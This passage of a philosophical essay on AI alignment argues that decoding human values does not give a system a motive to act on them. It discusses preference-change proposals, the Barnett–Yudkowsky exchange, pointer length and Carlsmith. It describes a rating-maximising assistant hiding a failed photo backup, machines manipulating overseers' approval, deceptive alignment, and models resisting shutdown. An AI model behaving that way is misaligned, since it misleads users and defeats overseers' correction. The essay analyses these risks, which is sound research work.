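| Natural shifts reward | That of the person she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave her natural development alone | It rules out helpful influence and often leaves little to do |
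| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The system is less capable, and influence that pays at once remains |
| Privileged reward | That of one state chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every state she could reach must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

Some of these are close to current practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and flattery can help sway their judgment.

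An assistant that serves someone's initial judgment can still change her, even though that judgment stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves that ambition urges him to pursue it. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward and has the same weakness, and it also has the problem of choosing which state to privilege.

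ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, looks the safest. Among the policies that pass its test, it picks one that can't be improved by one judgment without doing worse by another. But the protection depends on what counts as inaction. If the video service would otherwise show documentaries, two rants fail the test, because her original taste scores the rants 6 and the documentaries 12. If it would otherwise show a blank screen, worth nothing by either taste, two rants pass. ParetoUD can then choose them, because no other plan scores as high by her changed taste.

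Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no best policy when preferences change. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgment counts. That's a fair point about friends and teachers, but it doesn't give a developer anything to write down as U.

### Limits on influence in place of a message

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) abandon the goal of matching a fixed set of preferences. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should govern how they do it. In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from passing wants and practical goals to her sense of identity and broad values. The model tracks these layers and her beliefs, and it distinguishes what the system does from how its designers have it present things.

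Kanwal and Tran propose five standards for acceptable influence, which the video service example helps test. Reflective endorsement asks whether the person, judging by her preferences at the end, would reject what happened. After two rants she wouldn't, because by her changed taste they score 20 points, more than any other plan. After two documentaries she wouldn't either, because they score highest by her original taste. Both plans meet the standard, so it can't be used to choose between them. It relies on her final taste, which the service has already influenced. Carroll and colleagues' final reward has the same defect, though Kanwal and Tran use endorsement only as one constraint among several.

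Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes has such a conflict, and a system could end it by helping her quit or by persuading her that she doesn't care much about her health. Kanwal and Tran intend the first, but their formula measures only how much the layers disagree.

Bounded influence does better. It limits how far a person's preferences under the system can differ from what they would have been under some baseline, both in total and at any step. If the baseline service shows documentaries, a tight enough limit rules out the rants. It would also rule out the music teacher, unless the baseline were another teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the standard in education, which is sensible, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for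 addiction or discrimination, where leaving people's preferences alone may itself be harmful.

Epistemic integrity requires that the system not make people more mistaken, on average, about facts that shape what they want. This standard can be checked without relying on anyone's preferences, which is an advantage. It would stop rants that spread falsehoods, but not gripping rants that were accurate. The last standard, empowerment under uncertainty, requires a system to preserve a person's ability to shape her own future when it is unsure what she wants. Researchers often measure this ability by the mutual information between a person's actions and their outcomes. This is Shannon's quantity again, but here it measures her control over events rather than how well a machine has understood her.

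There is still a message, however. Within these limits, Kanwal and Tran's system tries to increase R*, the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole course of events. Nobody can observe R*, so the system estimates it from what the person says and does. R* is very close to Cao's U. It includes objective aspects of a good life as well as satisfied preferences, which may settle some cases that preferences can't. But somebody would still have to decide how much the viewer's later enjoyment of rants counts.

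They could delete R* and keep only the limits, but then the system would have no idea of what counts as helping people, and so no reason to do anything useful. Kanwal and Tran make much the same complaint about ParetoUD, which they expect would often recommend inaction.

Kanwal and Tran have changed how much the message has to contain. A viewer may have no settled view about documentaries and rants and still be quite sure that she doesn't want a machine to get her hooked. She can send that message, and the service can obey it without knowing which taste is really hers. But a service that can change her taste in videos may also be able to change how much she minds being hooked. So the limit has to hold even if she later says she no longer wants it, or at least until someone has checked why she changed her mind. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of such limits open and say that their five standards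 are one possible set.

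## The objection that understanding values is not caring about them

A viewer can tell a video service in one sentence that she doesn't want to get hooked. The service might understand her perfectly, including which videos would hook her and how she would feel afterwards. But if it picks videos to maximise viewing time, that understanding will help it hook her sooner, even though her message got through.

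Even if people's values were settled and a machine had decoded them without error, it would still need a motive to act on them. A motive in this sense doesn't require feelings. A chess program has one if it reliably picks the moves it rates most likely to win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, warns that a system could learn about human goals and still cause catastrophic harm unless it is correctly designed to align its own goals with what it learned.

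### A wish that the machine understands

In the early 2010s, writers on AI risk used a story to argue that telling a powerful AI to be good would not be enough to make it safe. In the story, someone asks a superintelligent machine to fulfil her values, and the result is a catastrophe. Stupidity or weakness can't explain this, because the machine is superintelligent, and nobody built it to hate her. But it could have known exactly what she meant and had no motive to do it.

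Intelligence gives a machine an accurate picture of the world, including people's values, but it doesn't determine what the machine pursues. The online explainer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* describes a machine with the goal of eradicating cancer as effectively as possible, which it could achieve by killing every living thing. The machine might know that nobody intended this, but its goal makes no reference to what people intended. It wouldn't be disobeying, because it would be faithfully pursuing the goal it has.

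Programmers could try to solve this by giving the machine the goal of doing what people mean. But they would have to put that goal into an early version, which may not yet understand what people mean, and they have no precise account of it themselves. A later version would understand it better than they do, but by then the goal would already have been written. They could add an instruction to adopt better values once the machine is clever enough to identify them, but they would also have to supply the criterion for "better". If they got that criterion slightly wrong, the machine would skilfully give itself the wrong values.

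The machine also wouldn't correct its goals just because it understood the mistake, since it would judge any correction by the goals it already had. A machine that only wants paperclips can work out that its makers would regret giving it that goal, but also that caring about their regret would lead to fewer paperclips.

Even if the argument is right, somebody might still discover how to make a machine care about what people really mean. But people would have to discover this before they build the machine, because they couldn't rely on its later intelligence to work it out for them.

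The argument is dated in one respect, because it assumes that programmers write goals by hand. Today's language models acquire whatever goals they have in training. These models also already understand much of what people mean, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### Whether such a machine would be incoherent

Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that stories like these contradict themselves. In the story that gives the paper its title, an AI instructed to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests.

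A machine that nobody can stop must reason extremely well, so it must know that its reasoning can fail. Abstract concepts such as happiness have no exact boundaries, probabilities can be wrong, and a machine with limited time has to cut its searches short. When its engineers say that the drip is a terrible mistake, that is good evidence that its reasoning has failed in some such way. Loosemore thinks the story makes sense only if the machine follows what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and never reconsiders its conclusions. It would then know that it was fallible but act as though it weren't. He expects a real machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take in as much context as possible, which would make it safe.

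*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies that nobody believes in the doctrine. Yudkowsky, one of Loosemore's main targets, expects the machine to update its beliefs in response to the protests and conclude, correctly, that people don't want the drip. He doesn't expect it to be certain that it is right. It would go ahead because its goal gives no weight to their objection.

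That seems right, and it removes the contradiction. A thief who learns that the owner wants her bicycle back hasn't found a mistake in his reasoning, because he wasn't trying to do what she wanted. In the same way, a machine that accounts for its own fallibility would check whether the drip produces as much happiness, by the machine's own measure, as it had calculated, and might adjust the dose.

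Even if the machine found a contradiction in its design, it could remove it in more than one way, and Loosemore doesn't explain why it would choose the way that suits people. He prefers designs in which many weak constraints jointly shape each decision, and points out that about seven billion human minds already work this way. But the car salesman has a mind of this kind too, and he still sold his customer the wrong car.

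Loosemore is more convincing when he suggests a safeguard. One part of the program could compare the machine's goals with what its programmers say they intended, and consult them before acting. Yudkowsky thought such checks were a good idea, but worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them.

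The answer depends on how someone builds the check. If the machine is designed to raise an approval score, rewiring the programmers' brains could be the most efficient way to do it. If it can't act until the programmers have agreed, with their brains as they are, then rewiring them also requires their agreement. Loosemore's version could well be safer, but it works because consulting people is part of the machine's motivation, which someone had to build in.

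### What people make of evolution's "intentions"

People can understand the process that shaped their desires and still act against what it selected for. They know that they have a sex drive because it led their ancestors to reproduce, and they use contraception anyway. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough* explains that natural selection gave people the urge to have sex without making them want to satisfy natural selection.

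Humans could in principle have cared only about spreading their genes. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines creatures like this, who would have sex only to reproduce and see no point in doing it with birth control. Humans are so different from these creatures that few would want to be like them. Another online essay, *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asks readers whether they would agree to die now if something made of their atoms would then spread their genes as effectively as physics allows. People who cared about genetic fitness above all would have a very strong reason to accept.

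*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason for the mismatch. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct, without thinking about winter. Their ancestors had to survive the cold long before any of them could have planned for it, and selection could produce an instinct for hiding nuts much more easily than an ability to plan. Human appetites arose in a similar way. Selection could easily link the taste of sugar to pleasure. To make people want nutrition as such, it would have needed to give them the concept of nutrition, the knowledge of which foods were nutritious, and a connection from that knowledge to their preferences. The objection concerns that last connection, since someone can learn about nutrition from a book and still want doughnuts.

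Contraception is good evidence that a mind can understand what a process selected for without being motivated by it. It is weaker evidence about how often this will happen in machines. Evolution had no intentions and communicated nothing. It also shaped people's motives before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness, so it could not attach a motive to that concept. The developers of a language model, by contrast, can start from a system that already has concepts such as honesty and help. Critics of the comparison add that "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is imprecise, since selection acts on genes over many generations and doesn't train any individual towards a goal.

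A man who learns that his breakfast is bad for his heart may give it up, but presumably because he already wanted to stay healthy. Someone who didn't want that would learn the same fact and keep eating the same breakfast.

### What mutual information leaves out

The mathematics of the channel model can't distinguish a machine that cares from one that doesn't. Let U be what a person wants and B a machine's belief about it. When decoding is perfect, I(U;B) = H(U). Another step follows, in which the machine chooses an action A in the light of B:

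U → B → A

By the data processing inequality, A can't carry more information about U than B does. But the inequality doesn't determine whether the machine will use its belief for her, against her or not at all.

It doesn't help to measure the information in the machine's actions. Suppose that a woman wants her window either open or shut, with equal probability. One machine always does what she wants and another always does the opposite. Anyone who knew which machine she had could look at the window and work out exactly what she wanted, so in both cases

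I(U;A) = 1 bit

Mutual information depends only on how reliably two things go together, so it would stay the same if a machine swapped "open" and "shut" in all its actions. A machine that completely ignored what a person wanted would score zero, so the measure can detect that kind of indifference, but it can't distinguish a machine that does what the person wants from one that reliably does the opposite.

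Cao's bound has the same limitation. When feedback conveys enough, the bound falls to zero, but it doesn't follow that the harm does.

### Two systems with the same beliefs

A user asks an AI system to copy her photographs to a new drive overnight. Some of them don't copy. In the morning the system can admit this or report that all went well. She will then rate its work out of ten.

| | Admit the failure | Hide the failure |
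|---|---|---|
| Worth to the user | 10 | −5 |
| Rating she will give | 4 | 8 |

If the system admits the failure, it helps her a lot, because she still has the old drive and can try again, but she is annoyed and gives it a low rating. If it hides the failure, she gives it an 8 and throws the old drive away.

Two systems could both know all of this and still act differently. One chooses whatever is worth most to the user, so it compares 10 with −5 and admits the failure. The other chooses whatever will earn the highest rating, so it compares 4 with 8 and hides the failure. They have the same beliefs about what she wants, how she will react and what she will lose, and neither has a false belief that a further message could correct.

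Suppose she explains that these are the only pictures she has of her late father. Both systems raise their estimate of what honesty is worth to her from 10 to 100. The rating-maximiser still hides the failure, because hiding it gets a rating of 8 and admitting it gets 4.

Teaching it more about her can even make things worse. If it wrongly believed that she would inspect the new drive and give a hidden failure a 2, it would admit the failure. Once it learned that she never inspects anything, it would stop admitting failures.

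The machine's conduct would change if she changed how she rates it. Suppose she inspects the drive on some mornings and gives a zero whenever she finds photographs missing. If she checks with probability q, hiding a failure earns 8(1 − q) on average, which is less than 4 once q is above a half. This remedy follows from LaCroix's economics and works here, but it becomes harder to apply as the machine's work becomes harder to check.

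Real systems may have mixed motives. If a system gives weight w to the user's good and 1 − w to her rating, it admits the failure when

10w + 4(1 − w) > −5w + 8(1 − w)

which requires w to be greater than 4/19, or about 21%. So it doesn't have to be a saint. But a system that gives her good a weight of 10% cares about her to some extent and hides the failure all the same.

On most nights every photograph copies successfully, and the truthful report is both the most useful and the best rated. The two systems then behave identically, so a long record of such nights wouldn't show which one she has. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes the same ambiguity in language model training data, where being helpful usually coincides with getting people to say you are helpful.

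Asking the systems about their values wouldn't reveal their motives either. Both know that an assistant should admit its failures, and both would say so, but the rating-maximiser would say it because people like that answer. MIRI's *The Problem* argues more generally that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. Experiments on language models have to look for cases where the motives lead to different actions.

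### Belief and desire

The two systems illustrate the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume. It holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act, but must combine with a desire or something like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) suggests that this is still the dominant view, though many prominent philosophers reject it.

*Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson, 2017) retells an example from Elizabeth Anscombe that shows why the objection appeals to people. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same. But the shopper fills the trolley to match his list, while the detective writes her list to match the trolley. If "butter" is on both lists but there is none in the trolley, the detective should correct her list,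 whereas the shopper should go and get some butter.

Beliefs are supposed to match the facts, like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, while desires guide action, like the shopper's own list. Decoding produces the first kind of list, a record of what somebody wants. That record could be complete and correct without anyone acting on it.

Opponents of Hume reply that some beliefs can move people without the help of a desire. Someone who resisted a strong temptation may explain that she believed it was the right thing to do, without mentioning any desire. According to the encyclopedia, such explanations are weak evidence because people are unreliable judges of their own motives, and the dispute remains open. The opponents have moral beliefs in mind, such as the belief that one ought to keep a promise. This matters for the channel model because they don't claim that believing someone else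 wants butter is enough to make a person buy it.

Moral judgments are the best candidates for a kind of understanding that motivates by itself. In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich describes a man who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, a friend convinces him that he morally ought to. The man says that settles the question, then sets off home to bed. He explains that he knows he ought to vote but doesn't see why that should give him any motive to do it. Most people would wonder whether he had really been convinced.

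Motivational internalists take this reaction at face value. In its simplest form, their view is that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it. Externalists think the connection, however common, depends on something else about the person, such as sympathy or a wish to be good.

Externalists rely on the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments competently but doesn't care. Internalists usually deny that such a person really makes moral judgments. R. M. Hare said that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call right or wrong. A criminal hoping for a shorter sentence might tell the judge that what he did was "wrong" in this sense.

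Depression is harder to dismiss, because a depressed person may sincerely judge that she ought to get up and feel no inclination to do it. Michael Smith therefore claims only that a person who judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it if she is practically rational, and severe depression can stop her from being so. Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's claim is true by definition and uninformative. She also cites patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain, who appear to reason normally about moral questions but seem to lack the usual motivation. Internalists have replied that these patients may not be making real moral judgments, or may be motivated after all.

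### The helium case

Some philosophers believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone cares about. One thought experiment casts doubt on whether a machine that discovered such facts would act on them.

Externalist realism is the view that moral facts exist and that someone could understand them fully without being moved by them. Suppose, for example, that reality contains an overriding moral requirement to make as much helium as possible, and that philosophers find a sound proof of it. Everyone understands the proof, but nobody wants to make helium. Some people might make it out of duty, or try to bring up their children to like making it, but however long they thought about it, they would never see the appeal. If externalist realism is true, a machine could learn every moral truth and still go on maximising its ratings.

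Internalist realists think the case is impossible because, if helium really were the highest good, anyone who fully understood why would come to want it. This idea is attractive, but it is hard to explain how a fact could change the motives of every mind that grasped it, whatever that mind cared about before.

It also wouldn't show that the channel model is right. A machine that had to follow the moral facts once it understood them would take its values from those facts rather than from the people who sent it messages. If the facts favoured making helium, it would make helium, and what it had learned about what people want wouldn't change its goal.

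On a third view, what someone should do depends on what she would care about if she understood everything. This links understanding to motive within each mind, but it also implies that a machine that cares only about paperclips, and still would after endless reflection, should make paperclips, even if it learns more about human values and uses that knowledge to predict who will interfere.

### Why internalism doesn't rescue the channel model

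Even if internalism is true, decoding human values would not by itself give a machine a motive to act on them. Internalists connect motives with the judgment that X is good, but decoding yields only the belief that humans value X.

People can easily understand a value without caring about it. A historian can know exactly what a Spartan thought of courage and obedience without approving of any of it. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, makes the distinction when discussing machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences. An action can satisfy a preference without being good, since whole societies have preferred to keep some of their members in subordinate roles because of their race or sex. A decoder's output is "good" in what Hare calls the inverted-commas sense. It is a report on what people call good, and an internalist has no reason to expect such a report to motivate anyone.

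In her defence of internalism, Bromwich accepts that an amoralist may sort actions into right and wrong just as other people do, but denies that this proves he understands moral judgments. She compares him to Albert, a character borrowed from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but his theory is that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if people sat on them. He applies the word correctly without understanding what a sofa is.

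Developers would normally test whether a machine had decoded people's values by checking whether it sorts cases as people do. On Bromwich's view, passing that test isn't enough for moral judgment, so a pass gives no reason to expect the machine to be motivated. An internalist could reply that a machine that really understood goodness would be motivated by it. But the developers would then have to find out whether the machine was motivated before they could tell whether it had understood, and internalism gives them no method for motivating it.

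A machine that did make moral judgments might still let people down. Simple internalism implies only that it would have some motivation to act on its judgments, and even the system that gave its user's good a weight of 10% had some motivation. The machine might also judge that what people want is wrong. Sparks thinks a good machine should be able to do this, and he may be right, but it would then be acting on its own judgment and against the message.

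### Systems that act on what people want

Defenders of the channel model have a better reply. For some designs, decoding does settle what the machine will do. Sparks describes a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. Such a machine chooses the action with the highest expected worth given the evidence:

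A = the action a that maximises E[U(a) | evidence]

where U(a) is what the action is worth to the person.

Suppose that, in the photographs example, only a few duplicates failed to copy. The machine assigns a 60% probability that the user wants to hear about something so minor. If she does, telling her is worth 10 and silence is worth −5. If she doesn't, telling her is worth −2, because it wastes her time, and silence is worth 1.

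Telling her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2

Silence: 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 1 = −2.6

So it tells her. She replies that she doesn't care about duplicates, and the machine lowers its estimate of the chance to 10%. Telling her is now worth −0.8 on average and staying silent is worth 0.4, so next time it stays silent. Her message changed its action by changing its belief. With this machine, the remaining problem is the one the channel model describes, and better communication will lead to better conduct.

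The machine's motive is to do what she wants, whatever that turns out to be. Smith thinks a similar motive in a person would be a kind of fetish, because the person would want only to do the right thing and would care about friends or justice merely as part of doing it. In a machine, this motive has a practical advantage, since a machine that cared about photographs for their own sake might keep pestering her about duplicates after she had stopped minding them.

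But the motive didn't come from her message. If she sent the rating-maximiser the same reply, it would form the same belief but keep quiet only if that improved its rating. Both machines would have received the same words and decoded them equally well, so the difference between them comes from what each maximises, which was fixed before she wrote anything. Similarly, a detective could copy down a customer's shopping list as well as a personal shopper could, but the shopper buys the butter because he has agreed to treat the customer's list as his own.

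She can't close the gap by sending a further instruction, such as "act on what I want and not on my ratings". The machine that already acts on her wants doesn't need it, and the rating-maximiser will use it, like every other fact about her, to get higher ratings. The instruction will work as she intends only if the machine already has a motive to follow instructions of that kind.

Training complicates this, because feedback changes the system itself. Developers can also have a model criticise its own answers against written principles and then train it on the results, so that its understanding of ethics helps shape its conduct. Signals from people can therefore produce a motive.

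A high rating does so by strengthening whatever in the system led to the answer, however, not by being understood. On nights when all the photographs copy, concern for the user and a drive for high ratings both lead to a truthful report, so her rating can strengthen either. When the copying fails, they lead to different reports. If the system then hides the failure and she doesn't notice, she gives it an 8 and strengthens the drive for high ratings.

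## How much is left to transmit once a system understands values

A user who gives a truthful report a high rating may strengthen the system's concern for her or its drive for high ratings. If the system is a language model, it probably understood both motives before she rated anything, because its training text included a great deal about people who care for others and people who flatter them. Her rating has to make the model's choices depend on honesty rather than on something else it understands, but it doesn't have to teach the model what honesty is.

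People who agree that a system understands values draw opposite conclusions about how much is left to transmit. Some think the system already has most of the information it needs, and a short pointer to the right concept would supply the rest. Others think that determining what the system acts on is a different kind of problem, which better understanding does little to solve.

### What GPT-4 seemed to settle

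Matthew Barnett (2023) put the optimistic case to MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, about half a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. He split the problem into two parts. The first, value identification, is obtaining a usable function or procedure that tells good outcomes from bad by human standards. The second is getting a system to care about the function's output.

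Barnett reads MIRI as having expected both to be hard. He cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom. Mickey orders it to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because his order left out everything else he wanted. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of how AI could go wrong.

GPT-4 didn't behave like the broom. It usually did what people meant, and it gave sensible answers when they asked which outcomes were good. Barnett concluded that it was probably on the way to identifying values about as well as an ordinary person can. He thought this went beyond understanding, because a system that merely understood people's values might lie about them or say nothing, whereas anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and read its verdict. Developers might soon be able to use such a model as the function they had lacked. (It would also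 return verdicts on questions where people have no view, so it doesn't answer the objection about missing messages.)

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. A year later, he regretted his careless wording and restated his point as one about behavior. Around 2015, he said, many people expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly to its logical extreme. Language models mostly carry out instructions as the user intended, so that expectation describes them poorly.

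### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He considered it straightforward in theory to get human values into a system's predictions, but hard to get them into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need bearings but which better bearings would not make possible.

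One argument for this asymmetry is that experience corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong preferences. If a machine believes a weak bridge will hold, the collapse shows it was wrong, but the same collapse gives a machine that wanted it no reason to change. This is convincing for a machine that learns without human intervention. During training, though, developers can penalise a bad preference whenever it shows in behaviour, so the argument applies mainly to preferences that stay hidden.

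An onlooker confused by the exchange summarized Barnett's argument, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. According to the summary, human values may be complicated, but "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short piece of code. The system would only have to care about the output of one function, however much that function had to compute.

A critic pointed out that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Calling a moral philosopher wouldn't solve it either. Ordinary people can already judge outcomes, so a machine that judges them equally well helps only if developers have a way to use that ability.

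The rebuttal was that the phone call fails for reasons that don't apply to a language model. A stranger knows nothing about the decision, couldn't absorb all the background, and would be slower and less clever than the machine calling. A language model built into the system would share the system's knowledge and could follow its reasoning at every step, which would be more like consulting someone as clever as you who is plugged directly into your brain.

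This is a good answer about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't explain why the system would follow it. The car salesman could have imagined all day what his customer would say and still sold her the saloon.

Yudkowsky also objected that nobody can connect a machine to an abstract function, because something physical has to deliver the verdicts, such as a person pressing a button. If the machine experiments to find out what controls the button, it may discover that drugging the person works very well. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because checking work tends to be easier than doing it, and developers can use other software to help them check. He may be right, but this is a claim about supervision, and people could accept or reject it regardless of how well they thought GPT-4 understood ethics.

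### Bits that nobody can use

A discussion under Wentworth's talk addressed the same issue in terms of information. Wentworth had described the central challenge as collecting enough bits about human values to narrow down the possible designs. A commenter objected that such bits are everywhere, since a camera pointed at almost anything in the modern world records some, but that nobody knows how to use them to pick out a system that will have particular effects.

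Wentworth answered that these were the same problem, because a recording that doesn't narrow the search contains no information about what people are searching for. The commenter replied that capacity is an upper bound. It limits how many distinct messages can get through but doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them well. For example, two people with an excellent telephone line but no common language have plenty of capacity and still need a translator.

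Imagine a woman who has to get into one flat in an enormous block of 1,024. She has a bag containing the keys to all of them, but the keys have no labels. Someone sends her a note that reads "613". Before the note, any flat could have been the right one, so it gives her

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits about the flat

The note gives her 0 bits about the key, because each key in the bag is as likely to be the right one as before. If the keys had labels, the same note would also give her 10 bits about the key.

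Wentworth would say that she has no information yet about the key, which is what she is looking for. The commenter would say that she has complete information about where she wants to go and a separate problem with her keys. Both are consistent descriptions of the same situation, but the commenter's is more useful here because it shows that sending her the flat number again, more clearly, won't help.

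For developers, the labels would be knowledge of which kinds of training produce which motives. Without labels, the woman could still try the keys one by one, and developers do something similar when they test their systems. But these tests are less conclusive than trying a key in a door, because a system with the wrong motive may still pass.

Wentworth then said roughly what the commenter wanted, that Shannon's formula measures how much information there is but not what it is about. He suggested that getting enough bits is less difficult than getting bits that are really "about" human values, which he thought was the same puzzle as making a mathematical objective refer reliably to things in the world.

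### Describing values to a system that already has them

The length of a description depends on what the listener already knows. Sending someone the full text of a long novel takes millions of bits. But if she owns a library of about a billion numbered books that includes the novel, 30 bits will identify it.

Computer scientists measure what is left to transmit with conditional complexity. Let V be human values, in some precise form, and let W be a system's world model, meaning everything it has learned about how the world works. K(V) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces V from nothing, and K(V|W) is the length of the shortest one that produces V given W as input. For a system that knows a great deal about people, K(V|W) could be tiny even if K(V) is huge.

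*The Pointers Problem* calls the practical task the "compressed pointer problem". Developers can't realistically write human values into a system, so they need a small amount of information that points at those values and makes the system do its best to learn them.

The remaining bits haven't disappeared. Up to a small constant c,

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + c

so whatever the pointer leaves out has to be in the library. A pointer can pick one value profile out of a million only if something has already distinguished the million profiles. But a language model learns to distinguish them in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Thirty trillion tokens, or word fragments, come to roughly 10¹⁵ bits of raw text, more than the network can store. Bits of that kind are very cheap compared with careful human ratings.

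This seriously weakens one old reason for pessimism, that human values are too complicated to convey. But it does so only if W contains V, and a person whose values are still forming hasn't written down the values they will hold next year.

### A billion pointers of the same length

Suppose the pointer to human values takes 30 bits. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, strings of that length. Some will point to nothing, and many will point to things like the price of tin, which training on helpfulness would never favour. The difficult cases are strings that point to something that usually agrees with human values.

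| What the pointer picks out | When it differs from what people value |
|---|---|
| What raters approve of | When raters miss something or like being flattered |
| What the developer's written rules say | When the rules didn't foresee the case |
| What a kind character in a story would say next | When kind words and kind actions come apart |

Wrong pointers, such as "what raters approve of", can be as short as the pointer to human values. A common way to model a preference for simple explanations is to weight each pointer by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so two 30-bit pointers get equal weight. If the pointer to human values took 30 bits and "what raters approve of" took only 25, the bits saved would give the wrong pointer 2⁵, or 32, times the starting weight.

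A better world model wouldn't remove approval's advantage over human values. It might shorten both pointers by ten bits, to 20 for values and 15 for approval, but approval would still have 32 times the weight. Human values do become easier to describe as models learn more, but so does everything else, and the difference in description length between values and the alternatives is what matters.

Training then adds evidence. Write V for the hypothesis that the system's choices depend on human values and R for the hypothesis that they depend on the raters' approval. By Bayes' rule,

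odds of V against R after training = odds before × P(ratings | V) / P(ratings | R)

where the two probabilities measure how well each motive fits the pattern of rewards. Apart from slips, approval fits that pattern perfectly, because the raters produced it. Concern for human values fits equally well when raters notice everything that matters, and worse whenever they reward a pleasing falsehood.

Suppose V's pointer is now five bits shorter, so V starts with odds of 32 to 1 in its favour. If each mistaken reward halves those odds, five mistakes make them even and ten make them 32 to 1 in favour of approval. More ratings from the same raters can't reverse this, because none of their ratings fits V better than R. Raters who checked more carefully would make fewer such mistakes, so V's lead would last longer.

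The numbers are invented, and a neural network doesn't store a list of pointers and compare them. Nobody has measured the length of either pointer in a real model. The pointer to "what raters approve of" could be the longer one, because it has to specify which people count as raters and what they can see.

Some pessimistic arguments rely on counting. If a system in effect draws its goal at random from a billion candidates, its chance of drawing the right one is one in a billion. Specifying one goal among a billion takes only about 30 bits, so the argument hardly depends on values being complicated. It does assume that the draw is close to random, and trained networks don't behave that way. Countless rules fit any given set of labelled photographs and go wrong on every other photograph, but a trained classifier usually recognises cats it has never seen.

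A more careful version of the counting argument concerns systems that understand their own training. A system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well for now, so that developers don't change the goal and the system can pursue it later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Each of these goals would then fit the ratings as well as human values do, and there could be so many that the system is more likely to have one of them than to have human values, even if each is unlikely. The argument depends on the order of learning, because the system must have a long-term goal and reason about its training before the ratings give it a more ordinary motive.

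### Concepts that arrive early

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, questions a central argument of Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book. They expect today's methods to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high ratings in training. Carlsmith points out that language models train first on human writing, so they have to learn very early what "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" mean. He grants that a system can know these concepts without being moved by them, but he thinks learning them early makes them more likely to structure its motives. Natural selection could not shape our ancestors' motives around the concept of genetic fitness, because they had no such concept.

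A plausible explanation is that training changes a network in small steps, and connecting behaviour to a concept the network already contains takes fewer changes than building a second copy of it. Existing concepts would therefore have an advantage over any goal that training had to construct from scratch.

Carlsmith's argument counts against the strangest goals much more than against familiar bad ones, such as seeking approval over honesty. People have written at length about pleasing others, passing inspections and getting good marks, so a model learns those concepts early, as it does honesty.

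Carlsmith supports this claim with evidence from existing models. Researchers who examine their internals often find representations that people can recognise, although he warns that these are the ones researchers are most likely to notice and report. Fairly basic training has produced well-behaved models, and their good behaviour carries over reasonably well to situations unlike those in training. Some models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, but mostly for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task, playing a role or protecting a principle they had learned. When he wrote, Carlsmith had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a bizarre long-term goal, though he added that this could change fast.

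Carlsmith isn't confident that the motives are human-like. He thinks it quite plausible that people would find current models' motives strange if they really understood the models, and he found some of the models' written reasoning creepy. His larger disagreement with the book is about how human-like the motives need to be. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures altered to fool them, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. He hopes that alignment can work similarly.

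It depends on what developers are trying to build. A system that optimised the whole future as hard as possible, and accepted no correction, would need values that were almost exactly right. Carlsmith would aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resist being shut down or seize power. They would have to refuse only in the situations they actually met. In the pointer example, a lot more of the billion candidates might then be acceptable. If a million of them were, training would have to supply about 10 bits of selection instead of 30:

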